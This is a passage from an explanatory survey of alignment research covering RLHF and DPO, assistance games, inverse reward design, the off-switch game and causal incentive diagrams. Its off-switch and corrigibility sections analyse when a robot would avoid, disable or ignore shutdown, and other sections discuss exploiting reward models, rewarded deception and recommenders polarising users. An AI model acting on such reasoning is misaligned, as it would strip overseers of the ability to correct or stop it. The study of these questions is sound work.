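The agenda's goal is to learn a single reward that does not encourage side effects, cheating when unsupervised or resistance to being switched off. Leike and colleagues argue that such a reward exists whenever acceptable behaviour is possible, because the agent could be rewarded only when its whole history so far is acceptable. This reward depends on the history, so Abel and colleagues' results about Markov rewards do not rule it out. It may still be impossible to learn from a practical number of judgements. Leike and colleagues also say that the approach's greatest weakness may be the agent's ability to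 exploit errors in the reward model. A later section covers the evidence.

### Training language models with RLHF

The method became widely known through language models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, a model that continued text, into InstructGPT, a model that followed instructions. They hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test, and then worked in three steps:

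1. The contractors wrote model answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another set of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the models. Ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons. The team fitted a reward model to these comparisons with the cross-entropy loss.
3. The model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored them. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) then adjusted the policy to raise the scores.

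The policy in the third step does not maximise the learned reward alone. For a prompt x and an answer y, it maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference policy π_ref is the model from the first step. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the new policy's answers, and it is zero when the two policies are the same. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. The penalty is used because the reward model was trained mostly on answers like the reference policy's, and its scores for very different answers may be wrong. The penalty also discourages the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

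Labellers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which had the same 175 billion parameters, in 85 ± 3 percent of comparisons. They still preferred InstructGPT's answers 71 ± 4 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

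Since many of the judges had also supplied the training data, the model might have learned only their personal tastes. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired new labellers, who preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. They also trained reward models on some groups of labellers and tested them on others. The reward models predicted 72 percent of the choices of labellers they were trained on and 70 percent of the choices of new ones. For comparison, training labellers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the reward models learned something the labellers shared, but the labellers were a small, selected group of contractors, and the team does not claim to have captured human values in general.

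InstructGPT was not significantly less biased than GPT-3, and training on the learned reward lowered its scores on several standard language tests. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training data greatly reduced this drop.

The paper also shows why a learned reward was useful for this product. About 57 percent of customers' use was open-ended writing and brainstorming, and only about 18 percent was classification and question answering, which are easier to score automatically. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers in nearly 80 percent of comparisons with GPT-3 fine-tuned on public collections of language tasks.

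### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF as Ouyang and colleagues used it requires a separate reward model and a reinforcement learning run in which the policy keeps generating new answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that designers can pursue the same objective without either. Their method, DPO, starts from the policy that maximises the reward minus the penalty. For a single prompt, this policy is

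π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z

Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*.

For example, suppose the reference policy shows the balanced feed 20 percent of the time and the polarising feed 80 percent, with rewards of 2 and 1 as before. With β = 1, the best policy shows the balanced feed about 40 percent of the time. With β = 0.5, the penalty for moving away from the reference is smaller, and the share rises to about 65 percent.

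Anyone who knows the two policies can also work backwards to the difference in rewards. At β = 1, the balanced feed's share rose from 0.20 to 0.405, and log(0.405/0.20) is about 0.70. The polarising feed's share fell from 0.80 to 0.595, and log(0.595/0.80) is about −0.30. These logarithms differ by 1, which is the difference between the original rewards.

A Bradley-Terry model needs only this difference. The term β log Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels, just as the added 5 did. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore write the loss for a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B directly in terms of the policy:

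loss = −log σ( β log[π(A)/π_ref(A)] − β log[π(B)/π_ref(B)] )

Training on this loss raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, and the largest updates come from pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. DPO removes the separate reward model, the reinforcement learning algorithm and the need to generate answers during training. It still needs human comparisons and a reference policy, and assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

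Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO at its best setting. When people compared the two methods' summaries directly, they preferred DPO's 58 percent of the time. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, and GPT-4 tended to favour longer and more repetitive summaries than people did unless the team also asked it about conciseness.

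The simplification gives up one of the advantages that Leike and colleagues wanted. A DPO policy contains a reward implicitly, but designers cannot inspect it before they train the policy, because the two are the same network. Standard DPO also learns from a fixed set of comparisons. The Pong agents went wrong when their feedback stopped early, but they were searching for high scores on a frozen reward model, which a DPO policy does not do. Rafailov and colleagues leave open how errors in the learned preferences would show up in their method.

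### Combining learned and verifiable rewards

By 2025, developers could combine a learned reward with programs that check answers, as DeepSeek-AI did with R1. These programs can check R1's mathematics and code, but not whether its answer to a general request is helpful. In the final stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-AI therefore used programs to check answers to reasoning problems, and reward models fitted to preferences to score the helpfulness and harmlessness of answers to general requests.

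Shi and colleagues describe feedback in practical systems in 2026 as a mixture of judgements from annotators, experts, reward models and automated tools. They ask how much an extra source helps when every source may be somewhat wrong. Their measure is regret, the total return that the agent loses over training compared with the best policy. With K episodes and M sources, their algorithm's regret grows roughly as

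√(K/M) + ω

where ω limits how far any one source's preference probabilities can depart, in total, from those of an ideal judge. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, 10,000 episodes with one source give a first term of 100, and four sources cut it to 50. More sources do not reduce ω, and Shi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence in the worst case.

The regret also depends on how the designers combine the sources. If they pool all the labels and treat them as unbiased, it can grow as ω√K. With ω = 20 in the same example, that is 2,000, compared with 70 for the method that allows for errors. These are worst-case results for an idealised setting, but they give a reason to weight sources by reliability instead of just collecting more labels.

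### Giving the judge assistance

Some tasks are too hard for people to judge unaided, because they are highly technical, like machine code, or because their effects may take a long time to appear. A rater who sees one day's news feed, for example, may not notice that a month of similar feeds would polarise the user. Supporters of learned rewards propose to help raters with such tasks.

One way to help teachers is to ask them better questions. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a robot that learns to carry coffee from demonstrations. Its teacher pays little attention to how close the robot comes to a person in its workspace. The robot estimates from the demonstrations which features the teacher neglected. It keeps what it learned about the others, such as the distance to a laptop, and treats the importance of the neglected feature as unknown. It then shows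 the teacher two movements that differ in their distance from the person, and tells the teacher to focus on that distance when choosing between them.

In simulation, discarding the unreliable estimates improved results by up to 30.8 percent over standard methods when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, discarding these estimates and providing the explanations each helped the robot recover the person's reward. The method requires a list of candidate features, so the robot cannot ask about anything missing from the list.

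Leike and colleagues propose a more ambitious form of help called recursive reward modelling. People first train an agent on a task they can judge alone. That agent then helps them judge a harder task, which lets them train a more capable agent, and so on. For example, reading a whole novel for every judgement would be too slow when training an agent to write fantasy novels, so assistants could summarise the plot, trace how each character develops and check the grammar. Each of these jobs is easier than writing the novel, and people can train the assistants with ordinary reward modelling. Unlike in Constitutional AI, where an AI gives feedback based on written principles, a person still judges the result.

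For the method to work, the assistants together have to cover everything that matters. If nobody checks whether the novel's ending makes sense, the author agent has no reason to write a good one. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose how to divide up the evaluation while another looks for gaps in the proposal.

They present this as a research direction, not a tested method, and say that its success is not guaranteed. The main open question is whether errors accumulate. A plot summary that leaves out a contradiction could lead the person to reward a bad novel, and the agent trained on that reward might later help judge something harder. If each round corrected more errors than it introduced, people could extend the method step by step to tasks far beyond what they could judge alone.

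## The case for agents that stay uncertain about what people want

Whether designers write a reward or fit one to people's judgements, the agent usually treats the result as its goal, mistakes included. If a user tries to stop it, the interruption can only reduce its reward. Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, instead propose an agent that tries to get the human what she wants but is initially uncertain what that is. This agent has a reason to ask questions, watch what she does and accept corrections, because all of these give it information about what she wants.

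### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues made this proposal precise in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They begin with two problems in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, where a robot watches a person and infers her reward. First, a robot that copies a coffee drinker's reward will try to get coffee for itself. The easy fix is to give the robot the permanent goal of maximising the person's reward. Second, the method assumes the person acts as if nobody were learning from her. A person who just makes coffee efficiently teaches the robot less than one who explains the steps, shows where the spare coffee is and lets the robot try.

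They therefore model the situation as a game between a human and a robot, which later work calls an assistance game. It consists of:

- a set of states s, and a set of actions for each player, aᴴ and aᴿ
- the probability of each next state, T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ)
- a reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which both players receive
- a parameter θ, which describes what the human wants and which only she observes
- a probability distribution over the first state and θ, which both players know
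- a discount rate γ

At each step, both players see the state and choose their actions, and each sees what the other did. The robot uses the human's actions to update its belief about θ. The shared reward has no term for the human's teaching or the robot's learning, but both can increase it.

In one of the paper's examples, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then works alone and can make either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

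When θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot and makes two staples, she earns 1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, she earns only 1, but the robot concludes that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. In the best pair of policies, she makes one of each whenever θ lies between about 0.45 and 0.55.

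This works only if the robot expects her to teach. A robot that expected her to act as if alone would take one of each to mean that θ is exactly 0.5. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what the robot should conclude from an action depends on the human's whole policy, including what she would have done if she had other goals.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that learned to navigate a grid from demonstrations, using 500 randomly chosen rewards. An expert who acted as if alone went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. When the expert instead tried to teach the robot, the demonstrations included other good areas, and the robot performed better.

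Games with hidden information are generally very hard to solve, but here the only private information is θ. The team proved that finding the best pair of policies reduces to a problem with one decision-maker and |S| × |Θ| hidden states, where |S| is the number of states and |Θ| is the number of possible parameters. This problem can still be hard, and the solution assumes that both players can agree on their policies in advance, which the team calls infeasible with real people.

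### Why the agent has to keep learning

Uncertainty alone does not make an agent cautious. In the paperclip game, the robot gets no more information once it starts work. The team proved that the robot's best policy is then to maximise the reward for the average θ under its belief. For example, if it believes θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1/3, it acts as if θ were 1/6. The same is true of an agent that fits a reward and then optimises it.

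An agent behaves differently if it can keep learning what people want while it acts. Suppose a robot is cooking dinner for someone who may or may not want fish. If it had fitted a reward to last month's meals, it would cook the dish with the highest predicted rating. In an assistance game, it could first chop the onions that both possible dishes need, then ask about the fish when it has to choose. Rohin Shah and colleagues used this kind of reasoning in 2020 to argue that assistance is better than reward learning. According to the summary of their argument in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), behaviour such as active learning can emerge because a single policy both learns the reward and chooses the actions.

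In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) add two criticisms of RLHF. Raters compare single responses, which discourages a model from asking a question first and answering later. Raters can also be fooled, so training can reward deception. In an assistance game, the agent's reward depends on what the human actually wants, so it gains nothing by winning approval for bad work.

### A written reward as evidence

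An uncertain agent can also learn from a written reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward a designer writes as evidence about her intended objective in the environments she had in mind.

In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps without lava and does not think to penalise lava. A robot that takes her reward literally may later drive through lava. But a reward with a heavy lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour on every map she tested, so the robot has no reason to think she left the penalty out on purpose.

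Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass squares crossed. Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote, w* the weights she intended, and φ̃ the average features of the robot's behaviour under w̃ on her training maps. The model assumes that

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

So Alice is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour that is good by her intended standard on the maps she tested. The coefficient β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w*. The robot never crosses lava on her maps, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever reward she writes. Her reward therefore provides no evidence about the lava weight, and the robot's belief about that weight does not change.

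The robot also needs a cautious way to use this belief. Suppose it loses 1 point for each step and can take either a ten-step path or a four-step path that crosses one square of lava. It assigns equal probability to losing 0 or 10 extra points on the lava. The short path has an expected loss of 4 + 5 = 9 points, compared with 10 for the long path, so a robot that maximised expected reward would drive through the lava. But in the worst case, the short path loses 14 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot choose the path with the best worst-case reward across a sample of plausible reward functions, which here is the long path.

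They tested the method on simulated grids that were 5 percent lava. In one version, two sensors agreed on all the training maps, but later one classified lava as the target and the other classified it as grass. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors agreed on. In a harder version, the robot had 50 noisy measurements of each square and no feature for lava. It still avoided lava more often than a robot that took the reward literally. The method worked less well when the reward used the output of a terrain classifier, which had already assigned each lava square to one of the familiar categories.

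Caution also has a drawback, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid even an unexpected pot of gold. The team suggests that the robot should ask the designer about such cases. The tests also used only simple linear rewards, which the team picked at random or set by hand rather than collecting them from real designers. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea to several environments. The designer writes a separate reward for each, and the robot combines them, treating each as separate evidence. Its authors found that designers had an easier time writing separate rewards than writing one reward for all the environments.

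### The off-switch game

The best-known argument for uncertainty concerns whether an agent will let people turn it off. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown because, in Russell's phrase, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this problem as a small assistance game. A robot is considering an action worth U to the human. She knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it act or switches it off.

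A human who makes no mistakes allows the action exactly when U is positive. The table shows the expected payoffs for two invented beliefs, both with this human and with one who makes the wrong decision 10 percent of the time.

| Robot's belief about U | Act at once | Switch off | Defer to a faultless human | Defer to a human who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 with probability 0.6, otherwise −20 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 4.6 |
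| +10 with probability 0.95, otherwise −5 | 9.25 | 0 | 9.5 | about 8.5 |

In the first case, acting at once has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. A faultless human blocks the action whenever its payoff would be −20, so deferring has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a faultless human, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The human's decision gives the robot information about the sign of U at no loss to the robot. A random shutdown, such as one caused by lightning, would give it no such information, so the robot would have no reason to leave itself exposed to one.

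The result changes when the human makes mistakes and the robot is confident. In the second case, deferring to a human who errs 10 percent of the time has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 5, or about 8.5, so the robot does better to act without asking. Deferring is better only if she errs less than about 2.6 percent of the time. In the first case, the robot should defer unless she errs more than about 43 percent of the time.

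The paper's error model is more realistic than a flat 10 percent error rate, because people in the model make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. It leads to a similar conclusion, that the robot's incentive to defer grows with its uncertainty and shrinks as the human becomes less reliable. The team accepts that deference is sometimes wrong. For instance, letting a toddler who is riding alone to preschool switch off a self-driving car would be irresponsible.

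A robot that is more uncertain than its evidence justifies makes poor choices about which action to propose, so designers cannot solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. In the team's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty also reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from, which suggests that deference will sacrifice more usefulness in agents that face complex decisions.

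### When the agent's beliefs are wrong

The theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human's reward are sound. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error can make them unsound. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. With probability 0.1, the robot's code contains a sign error and values the risky action at 2 + 52θ.

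A faulty robot values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human tells it about θ. When θ is 1, which happens 5 percent of the time, she loses 50. This lowers her expected payoff by 2.5, which is more than she can gain in the other cases. An off switch does not help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey the switch, she can ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which gives her an expected payoff of 0.9.

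Hard-coding also fails if the robot can avoid situations where the switch works. Carey tries giving the robot a large reward for shutting down, but then even a correct robot shuts itself down. He also tries a reward exactly equal to what it would have received by continuing, but then the robot avoids the switch whenever doing so brings even a small gain, such as being able to use the switch's parts for something else.

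In 2017, Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed a safeguard in which the robot obeys for a trial period and checks whether its model predicts the human's orders. If the predictions are poor, it defers to her from then on. Carey answers that some errors would pass this check. A robot that cannot tell two actions apart and always carries out the worse one would still predict her orders perfectly, because it would record both as the same action.

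A related worry is that deference disappears as the agent learns. In the second case above, if the probability that the action is good rises from 0.95 to 0.99, the robot should defer only to a human who errs less than about 0.5 percent of the time. A robot that is certain should defer only to a human who never errs. "The Off-Switch Game" also warns that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

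*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether this kind of behaviour is desirable or a flaw. Defenders can reply that an agent with correct beliefs disobeys only when disobeying helps the human. *Human Control* (2023), by Carey and Everitt, gives conditions under which the agent shuts down whenever an attentive human would ask it to. Among other things, the agent must be able to work out the hidden facts about the human's values, know what she has observed and be able to control whether it shuts down. She must also not ask for unnecessary shutdowns.

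The reply is correct about the idealised agent, but people want an off switch mainly in case the agent is not ideal. Carey prefers an agent that has a small, separately verified shutdown module and no incentive to remove it. The module would still work when the rest of the system contains errors. He thinks such an agent could be described as playing an assistance game, so his objection is to relying on uncertainty alone.

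### When the human knows less than the agent

An agent can have a reason not to defer to a human if it has information she lacks, even when its beliefs are correct and she is rational. Garber and colleagues show this with an example in which an assistant has code that would delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

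| Human's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human cannot tell which code it has. Her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an expected payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which gives an expected payoff of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. No other pair of policies does as well.

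The problem would disappear if the assistant could describe its code, because the human would then allow only the two good combinations, for an expected payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that the assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything the assistant knows, or if it can tell her everything it has observed.

Partial improvements in information or communication can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always defers when the human sees only the first digit of the version number. When she sees the full number, the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the best policy has the assistant run one kind of code without asking. Letting the assistant send one more possible message can have the same effect. These results assume a single round in which asking doesn't reduce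 the payoff, so they don't show how often the problem would occur in longer interactions.

In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) note two further difficulties for an agent that serves several people: impossibility theorems about voting apply, and people may misrepresent what they want in order to influence the agent. They study a game in which people show their preferences by choosing among options for themselves, so someone who exaggerates has to accept a worse option.

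### An assistant that builds houses

For years, researchers tested assistance games only in very small worlds, usually with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger test in the block-building game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human and an AI assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, but only the human sees the blueprint. Both players gain one point each time a block is correctly placed or removed and lose one point for each mistake. The assistant can help with some tasks, such as digging a foundation, while knowing little about the goal, but it needs to know a lot to add the final decorations.

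An assistant trained with PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, could build a house when it knew which one the human wanted, but it helped little when it didn't know. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own actions made it slightly more active, but the researchers warn that an assistant trained this way might stop the human from working so that it could do the work itself.

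The team's algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each position and what the human will do next. A search then uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, searches in a similar way but with known rules. With a simulated human, the assistant built about 27 percent of the house and reduced the human's building actions from about 200 to 158. The best PPO version built about 7 percent.

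The simulated human also had to behave like a real one. Models that assumed nearly optimal play predicted real players' moves badly and built houses too quickly, while those that imitated recorded games predicted the moves well but built too slowly. The team produced the best assistants by combining imitation with planning, using recordings of only five people.

They then asked real people to build the same house alone and with three different assistants. The participants rated each assistant's helpfulness out of 5:

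| Assistant | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Trained to imitate an expert assistant | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Expert human | 4.0 |

Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. For example, when a player removed one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant removed others like them.

This is good evidence that an agent can infer a complicated goal while it works, but it is weaker evidence that assistance games are better than RLHF. The team compared AssistanceZero with imitation, which is only the first stage of RLHF, because they thought raters would struggle to judge single moves such as a step to the left. The experiment also avoided Carey's problem, because the training houses came from the same collection as the test houses and the reward had no errors. It did not test whether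 the assistant would accept being switched off.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. The model would talk over several turns with a simulated user who has a hidden task, and another language model would judge whether the task was done. The model would then have a reason to ask questions and would gain nothing by fooling the user, though it could still gain by fooling the judge, because the judge's verdict would be a proxy reward.

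### How well an efficient assistant can do

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask how close an assistant can get to the best possible performance with a practical amount of computing. In each round of their game, the human sees her current preference and acts. The assistant sees her action but not her preference, and responds. Both then see the reward they share. Her preference may change from round to round.

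The number of pairs of policies grows exponentially. With ten preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵ pairs, or about 30 billion. The team nevertheless found efficient algorithms for both players. Over many rounds, the players' average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The total shortfall from this target over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4), or as √T if the players share a codebook at the start.

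They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. RP is a class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve quickly, and NP contains many problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The limit applies to the worst case, so an assistant can still do much better in a particular game, such as one about building houses.

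The guarantee also requires the human to follow her half of the algorithm, which real users would not do. It also requires the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before the first round. The team proves that learning to assist faces fundamental limits when later preferences can depend on earlier rounds, as they do when a recommender's posts change its users' opinions.

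## The case for analysing incentives with causal diagrams

It is harder for an assistant to learn people's preferences if its own actions change them, as the posts a recommender shows can. Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey and their colleagues ask whether the reward gives the agent an incentive to change those preferences. They argue that designers can often find out before training by drawing a causal influence diagram and following its arrows.

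Someone who doesn't know how a chess program works can still expect it to capture a queen when it gets the chance. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that such predictions assume only that the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goal. The predictions also depend on the environment. Pilots have a reason to climb to a safe altitude, but a safe altitude for a helicopter may not be safe for an aeroplane. An account of an agent's incentives therefore has to describe what causes what in its environment.

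A causal diagram applies to every recommender that gets its reward in the same way, whatever its architecture, whereas a test of a trained recommender provides evidence about only that one. Designers can also draw the diagram without knowing how strongly posts affect opinions.

### Structural causal influence models

A diagram contains no numbers. To add them, Everitt and colleagues use a structural causal influence model, which has four parts:

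- a causal influence diagram in which each variable has a finite number of possible values
- a noise variable for each node, which stands for everything the diagram leaves out
- a function for every node except the decision, which gives the node's value from its parents and its noise
- a probability distribution for the noise variables, which are independent of one another

Choosing a policy determines the probability of every event in the model. An optimal policy maximises expected total utility.

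In the recommender example, the function for opinion returns "polarised" after a political post and "neutral" after an apolitical one. For the click, let the noise be a whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely. The user clicks if the number is at most ten times the click rate. A polarised user, who clicks on political posts at a rate of 0.8, therefore clicks on one when the number is 8 or less. A neutral user, whose rate is 0.4, clicks when it is 4 or less.

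Keeping the noise separate lets us ask what the same user would have done in other circumstances. Suppose the number is 6 and the recommender shows a political post. The user becomes polarised and clicks. With the same number and post but a neutral opinion, she would not have clicked. The same is true of 5, 7 and 8, so in four cases out of ten, the user clicks only because the post changed her opinion.

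### Four questions and their tests

Everitt and colleagues define four concepts. Each answers a question about a variable X, and each has a test that needs only the graph.

| Concept | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Would the agent do better if it could observe X before deciding? | X can provide information about a utility that the decision affects, beyond what the agent already observes |
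| Response incentive | Does every optimal policy respond to changes in X? | A directed path runs from X to the decision through a useful observation |
| Value of control | Would the agent do better if it could set X itself? | A directed path runs from X to a utility without passing through a useless observation |
| Instrumental control incentive | Can the decision change the agent's utility by changing X? | A directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility |

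An arrow shows only that one variable may influence another, so a graph cannot prove that a particular system has an incentive. A graph "admits" an incentive if at least one model with that graph has it. For example, the recommender's graph admits an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion. If neutral and polarised users clicked at the same rates, the graph could stay the same, but the recommender would gain nothing by changing anyone's opinion.

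Everitt and colleagues prove that all four tests are sound and complete. A test is sound if, whenever it finds no incentive, no model with that graph has one. It is complete if, whenever it finds a possible incentive, at least one model with that graph has it, so no other sound test could rule out more cases using the graph alone. If the graph is correct, designers can therefore rely on a negative result, while a positive one gives them a reason to check the model's numbers.

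### Information and responses in grade prediction

In one of the team's examples, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The model's inputs are each applicant's gender and high school, and it receives utility for accuracy. In the diagram, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the quality of her education, and her education affects her grade, but gender affects none of these.

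A variable has value of information if the agent's best possible expected utility is higher when it can observe the variable than when it cannot. Suppose half the applicants come from a school whose students average 70 and half from one whose students average 60. If the university scores the model on squared error, the best prediction without observing the school is 65 for everyone, which is five marks from the average at either school. Observing the school removes this error, so the school has value of information, but gender does not.

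The graphical test uses a rule called d-separation, which determines when one variable can provide information about another. Information can flow along a chain of causes, A → B → C, or between two effects of a common cause, A ← B → C, unless someone has observed B. If A and C both cause B, neither provides information about the other until someone observes B or one of its effects. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an alarm that either a burglar or a small earthquake can set off. Once the alarm sounds, hearing about an earthquake makes a burglar less likely.

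To test X, an analyst treats the decision and the agent's other observations as known, then checks whether X still provides information about a utility that the decision affects. Race fails this test when the model can see the school, because the only path from race to the grade runs through the school.

A variable can have value of information even if the agent cannot observe it. In another of the 2019 examples, a program uses a person's step count to recommend how many calories she should eat. Her physical activity has value of information, although the program cannot measure it directly. An estimate of her walking distance based only on the step count has none, because it adds no information beyond the step count itself.

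A variable X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. A policy responds to X if, for at least one setting of the noise, intervening on X would change the decision while the policy stays the same. To test for a response incentive, one first deletes the dotted arrows from observations that the agent can ignore without loss, which gives the minimal reduction of the graph. One then looks for a directed path from X to the decision.

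In the grade example, this step deletes the arrow from gender but keeps the one from the school, so a path still runs from race through the school to the predicted grade. If an applicant from the school that averages 60 would have gone to the other school had her race been different, the best model predicts 60 for her but would then have predicted 70. Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a decision is counterfactually fair only if it would have been the same had the sensitive attribute been different. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies violate this standard exactly when the attribute has a response incentive. A model could also treat applicants differently by gender, but this would not improve its predictions.

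Race has a response incentive but no value of information. Adding an applicant's race to a model that already has her school would not improve its predictions, but those predictions still depend on race through school. If the university removes school from the model's inputs, the predictions stop responding to race but become less accurate. Race then has value of information, so the model would use an applicant's race if it were available, or another input that correlated with race.

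Not everyone would call the original model unfair. Carey and colleagues discuss a similar case in which a program predicts car accidents from people's addresses, and race affects where they live. Some critics of counterfactual fairness accept such an influence if it passes through a reasonable factor, as an address arguably is. The graph shows how race affects the prediction, but people have to decide whether that influence is fair.

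Designers sometimes want an agent to have a response incentive, such as when it should obey its off switch. In a post in their series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues note that the graph shows only whether the agent has an incentive to respond, not whether it will respond appropriately. For example, an agent could respond to someone reaching for the switch by locking the door.

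### Control in the recommender example

A variable has value of control if the agent could expect more utility by choosing that variable's function as well as its own policy. A graph admits value of control for a variable if the minimal reduction contains a directed path from that variable to a utility. This includes variables that the agent cannot affect. In a fuller diagram of the recommender, the user's original opinion influences both her opinion at the time of the click and a model of her that the recommender consults before it chooses a post. The graph admits value of control for the original opinion, although no post can change what the user thought before she saw it. Similarly, a chess program would benefit if its opponent resigned at once. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues defined incentives in this broad way in 2019, and Carey and colleagues objected a year later that the definition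 overstates the incentives that shape a policy.

An instrumental control incentive also requires that the agent's decision can affect the variable. Let X(d) be the value that X would have if the agent chose d. Let U(X(d)) be the total utility if X took this value but everything else still followed from the agent's actual decision. Then X has an instrumental control incentive if, for every optimal policy, there is some possible observation o and some alternative decision d for which

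E[U(X(d)) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

With the invented click rates, the recommender's only optimal policy is to show the political post, which earns 0.8. The alternative, the apolitical post, would have left the user neutral, and a political post shown to a neutral user would earn 0.4. Because these values differ, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the definition by imagining that the agent makes two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. For the recommender, the first copy is the post that shapes the user's opinion, and the second is the post she can click on. The four click rates, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.8, correspond to the four possible pairs of copies. If the second copy is political, changing the first from apolitical to political raises the rate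 from 0.4 to 0.8. X has an instrumental control incentive if changing the first copy makes a difference like this.

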